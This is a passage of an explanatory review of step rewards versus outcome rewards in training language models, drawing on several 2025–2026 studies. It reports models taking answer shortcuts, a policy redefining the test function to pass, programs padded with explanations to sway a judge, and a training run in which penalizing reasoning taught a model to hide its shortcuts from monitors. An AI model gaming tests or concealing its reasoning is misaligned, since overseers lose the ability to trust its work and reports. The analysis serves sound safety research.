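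The rise with difficulty is better supported than any single percentage. Judged against human experts' labels, the panel missed 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of sound solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. But at those error rates, the panel would undercount shortcuts only if they made up more than about 30% of the solutions. Below that share, it would overcount them, because false alarms would outnumber misses.

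The rate of shortcuts also varied by collection, from 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark, to 42% on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas. If so, the short answers that a program can check most easily are also the ones most prone to shortcuts, which is a weakness of outcome rewards.

The researchers then told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up on a problem. With the strictest instructions, the shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost correct answers were evidently ones the models couldn't derive.

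A step reward might miss these shortcuts, because every line of a shortcut can be true. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplies runs of six primes until the product matches. A judge checking these steps for correctness would find no errors, and a reward based on value would favour them because they lead to the answer.

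It is debatable whether a step judge should penalize this search. Ren and colleagues count it as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so if the arithmetic is right, the matching product proves the answer. By contrast, a general formula doesn't follow from three cases. A step judge can penalize that formula by checking whether each claim follows from what precedes it. To penalize the prime search, it would need information about which method the problem was supposed to require.

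The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show that outcome rewards caused the shortcuts. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts, but Claude Opus 4.8 took more than the version before it.

### Adding step checks to the outcome reward

Zhang and colleagues, whose small arithmetic models had trained only on artificial problems, tested in December 2025 whether checking steps during training makes solutions more valid. Their program converts each solution into a network of quantities. It then compares every quantity with the reference solution, including its value and the other quantities it depends on. The share that match is the process score $R_{\text{pv}}$, and the mixed reward is

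$$R = \alpha R_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{pv}}$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is the usual outcome reward. A stricter version pays the outcome reward only if every quantity matches.

The four attempts at the baker problem show how the rewards differ. The table uses $\alpha = 0.2$, the mixture that worked best, and gives the GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Rollout | Outcome only | Mixed | Strict |
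|---|---|---|---|
| A: 24, 9, 3 bags | 1 (+1) | 1.00 (+1.18) | 1 (+1.73) |
| B: 24, 11, 3 bags | 1 (+1) | 0.73 (+0.45) | 0 (−0.58) |
| C: 24, 9, 6 bags | 0 (−1) | 0.53 (−0.09) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D: 20, 5, 1 bag | 0 (−1) | 0.00 (−1.55) | 0 (−0.58) |

The mixed reward still reinforces the lucky solution B, though less than the sound solution A. The strict reward penalizes B, but it gives C no credit for its two correct steps. It would also provide no signal for a group without a flawless solution. Both rewards assign one number to the whole rollout, so neither indicates which step was wrong.

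Both did better than the outcome reward, and the policies made fewer structural errors, such as leaving out a quantity the answer depends on. The improvement extended to problems longer than any in the reinforcement-learning data, so the policies had learned something more general than how to solve their training problems.

This result shows that the policy produced more valid solutions, but not necessarily more right answers. An attempt counted as correct only if its steps matched too, so the test measured what the new reward reinforced. The score could have risen because the policy got more answers right, or because fewer of its right answers came with faulty steps.

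The quality of the check also matters. Palandye and colleagues' program checked only for matching intermediate results, so a policy could write contradictory reasoning between those results without losing reward, and few of the solutions it learned to write were valid.

### Partial credit for passed tests

Giving points for part of a task differs from judging how the policy did it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested partial credit on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The policy, Qwen3-4B, could make a wrong program pass by redefining the function that ran the tests. When the reward was for passing every test, the policy learned to do this in every run without a monitor.

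When the researchers gave credit in proportion to the number of tests passed, reward hacking became about as common as before. It began slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The small delay may be due to how GRPO compares rollouts. Suppose one of four programs disables the tests and earns 1, while the other three fail. If failed programs earn nothing, the cheating program gets an advantage of +1.73. If they earn 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for the tests they pass, its advantage falls to +1.17, though it still earns the highest reward. Wong and colleagues did find that the first 50 hacks had a lower average advantage with partial credit.

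Partial credit still depends on the test results, so a program that disables the tests gets full credit. A judge that reads the program has more than the test results to go on, because it can see that the test function has changed. A judge of reasoning would also look at how the policy arrived at the program. The experiment didn't test judges of reasoning, because Wong and colleagues had the model write its programs without reasoning first.

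Partial credit also caused a new problem in two runs, where responses grew until they hit the length limit. Some programs that passed a few tests earned less than their group's average, and on hard problems a long, useless response could compare well with them.

### A judge for medical reasoning

Outside arithmetic, no program can compare reasoning with a complete reference, so *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the judge. Its policies answered medical questions by reasoning, searching for evidence, and reasoning again. Clinicians helped write yes-or-no criteria for five parts of this work: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the decision. The judge applied the relevant criteria to each step, and training added the step's standardised score, with a weight of 0.05, to the outcome advantage.

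The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3. The last column shows results for policies trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's successful solutions before reinforcement learning.

| Policy and reward | No demonstrations | Demonstrations first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, outcome only | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, outcome plus step | 47.8% | 47.1% |
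| 4 billion parameters, outcome only | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion parameters, outcome plus step | 61.2% | 59.5% |

Here a step reward did replace demonstrations for the policy. Imitation helped when the policy learned only from outcomes, adding five points for the smaller model, but once the policy had the step reward, imitation no longer helped. The step reward still relied on knowledge from other models, because the judge was a stronger model and the researchers had refined the criteria on 300 solutions from a teacher model.

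The evidence for better reasoning is less independent than the evidence for better accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter policy's score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 23.3 to 41.4, but training rewarded the same criteria that this score measures. Some of the rise could come from wording that the judge likes, as in the experiments on exploiting process reward models. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also report case studies in which clinicians' annotations of the reasoning favour the trained policy.

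"Faithful" in the paper's title means that the retrieved evidence supports the reasoning. In much other research on language models, it means the written reasoning reflects what led the model to its answer. A judge that sees only the text can check whether the evidence supports the reasoning, but it can't observe what determined the answer.

### When the text does not show the cause

A language model uses its whole network to calculate each token, but the text records only the tokens. A model might recall from pre-training that the baker fills three bags and then write three correct lines that lead to that number. A step reward would give those lines full marks. The reasoning would be valid but not an honest account of where the answer came from.

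Many developers read a model's reasoning to find out whether the model is cheating. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the text may become less useful for that purpose. In October 2026, Google disclosed a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during one training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

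Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

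Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start (89 openly discussed and 11 silent), there would be 126 at the end (about 80 openly discussed and 46 silent). Silent shortcuts would have about quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. The 61% measures how often certain terms appeared, and a developer who tracked only those terms would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

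A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a penalty can teach a policy not to mention its shortcuts. In a group of four rollouts, two honest attempts fail and earn 0. Two rollouts take a shortcut and earn 1, but one of them mentions the shortcut in its reasoning and loses 0.5. GRPO gives the rollout that hides the shortcut an advantage of +1.51, the one that mentions it +0.30, and the honest failures −0.90 each. Raising the penalty to 2 lowers the advantage for mentioning the shortcut to −1.41, but the rollout that hides it still gets +1.41. The policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, but in this example giving it up also loses the reward.

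Google's comparison with a similar run supports this explanation. In that run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the reward, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier research where penalizing signs of cheating in a model's reasoning failed to stop the cheating and led the model to disguise its reasoning.

The disclosure is still limited evidence about step rewards. It concerns one small run that was not part of any production model, and the penalty targeted shortcuts instead of scoring every step. The effect may also vary between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models do better than OpenAI's on a benchmark of how well models control what they write in their reasoning, and this control might make concealment easier for them to learn.

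### Actions, submitted solutions and private reasoning

The objection is weakest when the step reward scores actions that a program can check. In Hu and colleagues' command-line tasks, the agent's files are right or wrong regardless of what the agent wrote about them, so a dishonest explanation doesn't raise the reward.

Agents can still perform actions for show, as the film-editing agents did when they kept inspecting footage. FaithMed's judge can confirm that a policy searched for evidence, but not that the search influenced the answer, which the policy may have settled on beforehand. A developer could test for this by changing the retrieved passages and checking whether the answer changes.

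Whether the objection matters for the steps of a submitted solution depends on what readers need from the solution. A valid proof establishes its theorem even if the model had memorized the result and worked backwards, so DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier can check a proof without information about how the policy found it. The reasons given for a medical recommendation, however, usually support it without proving it. A doctor may trust the recommendation partly because it seems to follow from the patient's test results. If the model would have recommended the same drug whatever the results were, even a sound explanation is misleading.

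Rewarding a submitted solution also creates pressure to persuade the judge. Wong and colleagues trained policies with a penalty from a judge that read only their programs. A block of explanation followed 5% of the cheating programs without the judge and 29% with it, and the judge was slightly less accurate on programs with explanations. They also cite evidence that penalizing outputs alone may make a model's reasoning less open, so hiding the private reasoning from the judge may not fully protect it.

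The objection is strongest against rewards for private reasoning, the text that a model writes before its submitted answer. This text is useful to developers because it may reveal what the model is doing, and nobody needs it to be presentable. A judge that penalizes suspicious steps rewards the model for not writing them down. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

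Even here, the pressure depends on what the step reward measures. A judge of correctness scores the content of the text. A reward based on sampled continuations only measures whether the text helps the policy reach a right answer, so it does not directly penalize a candid sentence about a shortcut. It will reinforce a shortcut that works, but so would an outcome reward. A model trained to predict value is less safe than sampled continuations, because it takes the text as input and may respond to style.

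Some reasoning is also hard to hide because the model needs it. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step has to write down the intermediate results to get the answer. But it can disable tests without first writing that it intends to. Training pressure on private reasoning could therefore remove the sentences that developers most want to see while leaving the useful calculations in place.

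Many experiments on step rewards in mathematics used models that submitted their working as the solution. Newer reasoning models often keep their working private and submit a separate solution, and on hard competition problems the private working makes up most of the text. Restricting step rewards to submitted solutions would avoid the most direct pressure on models to conceal their reasoning, but it would leave tens of thousands of tokens of private working without step-by-step feedback.
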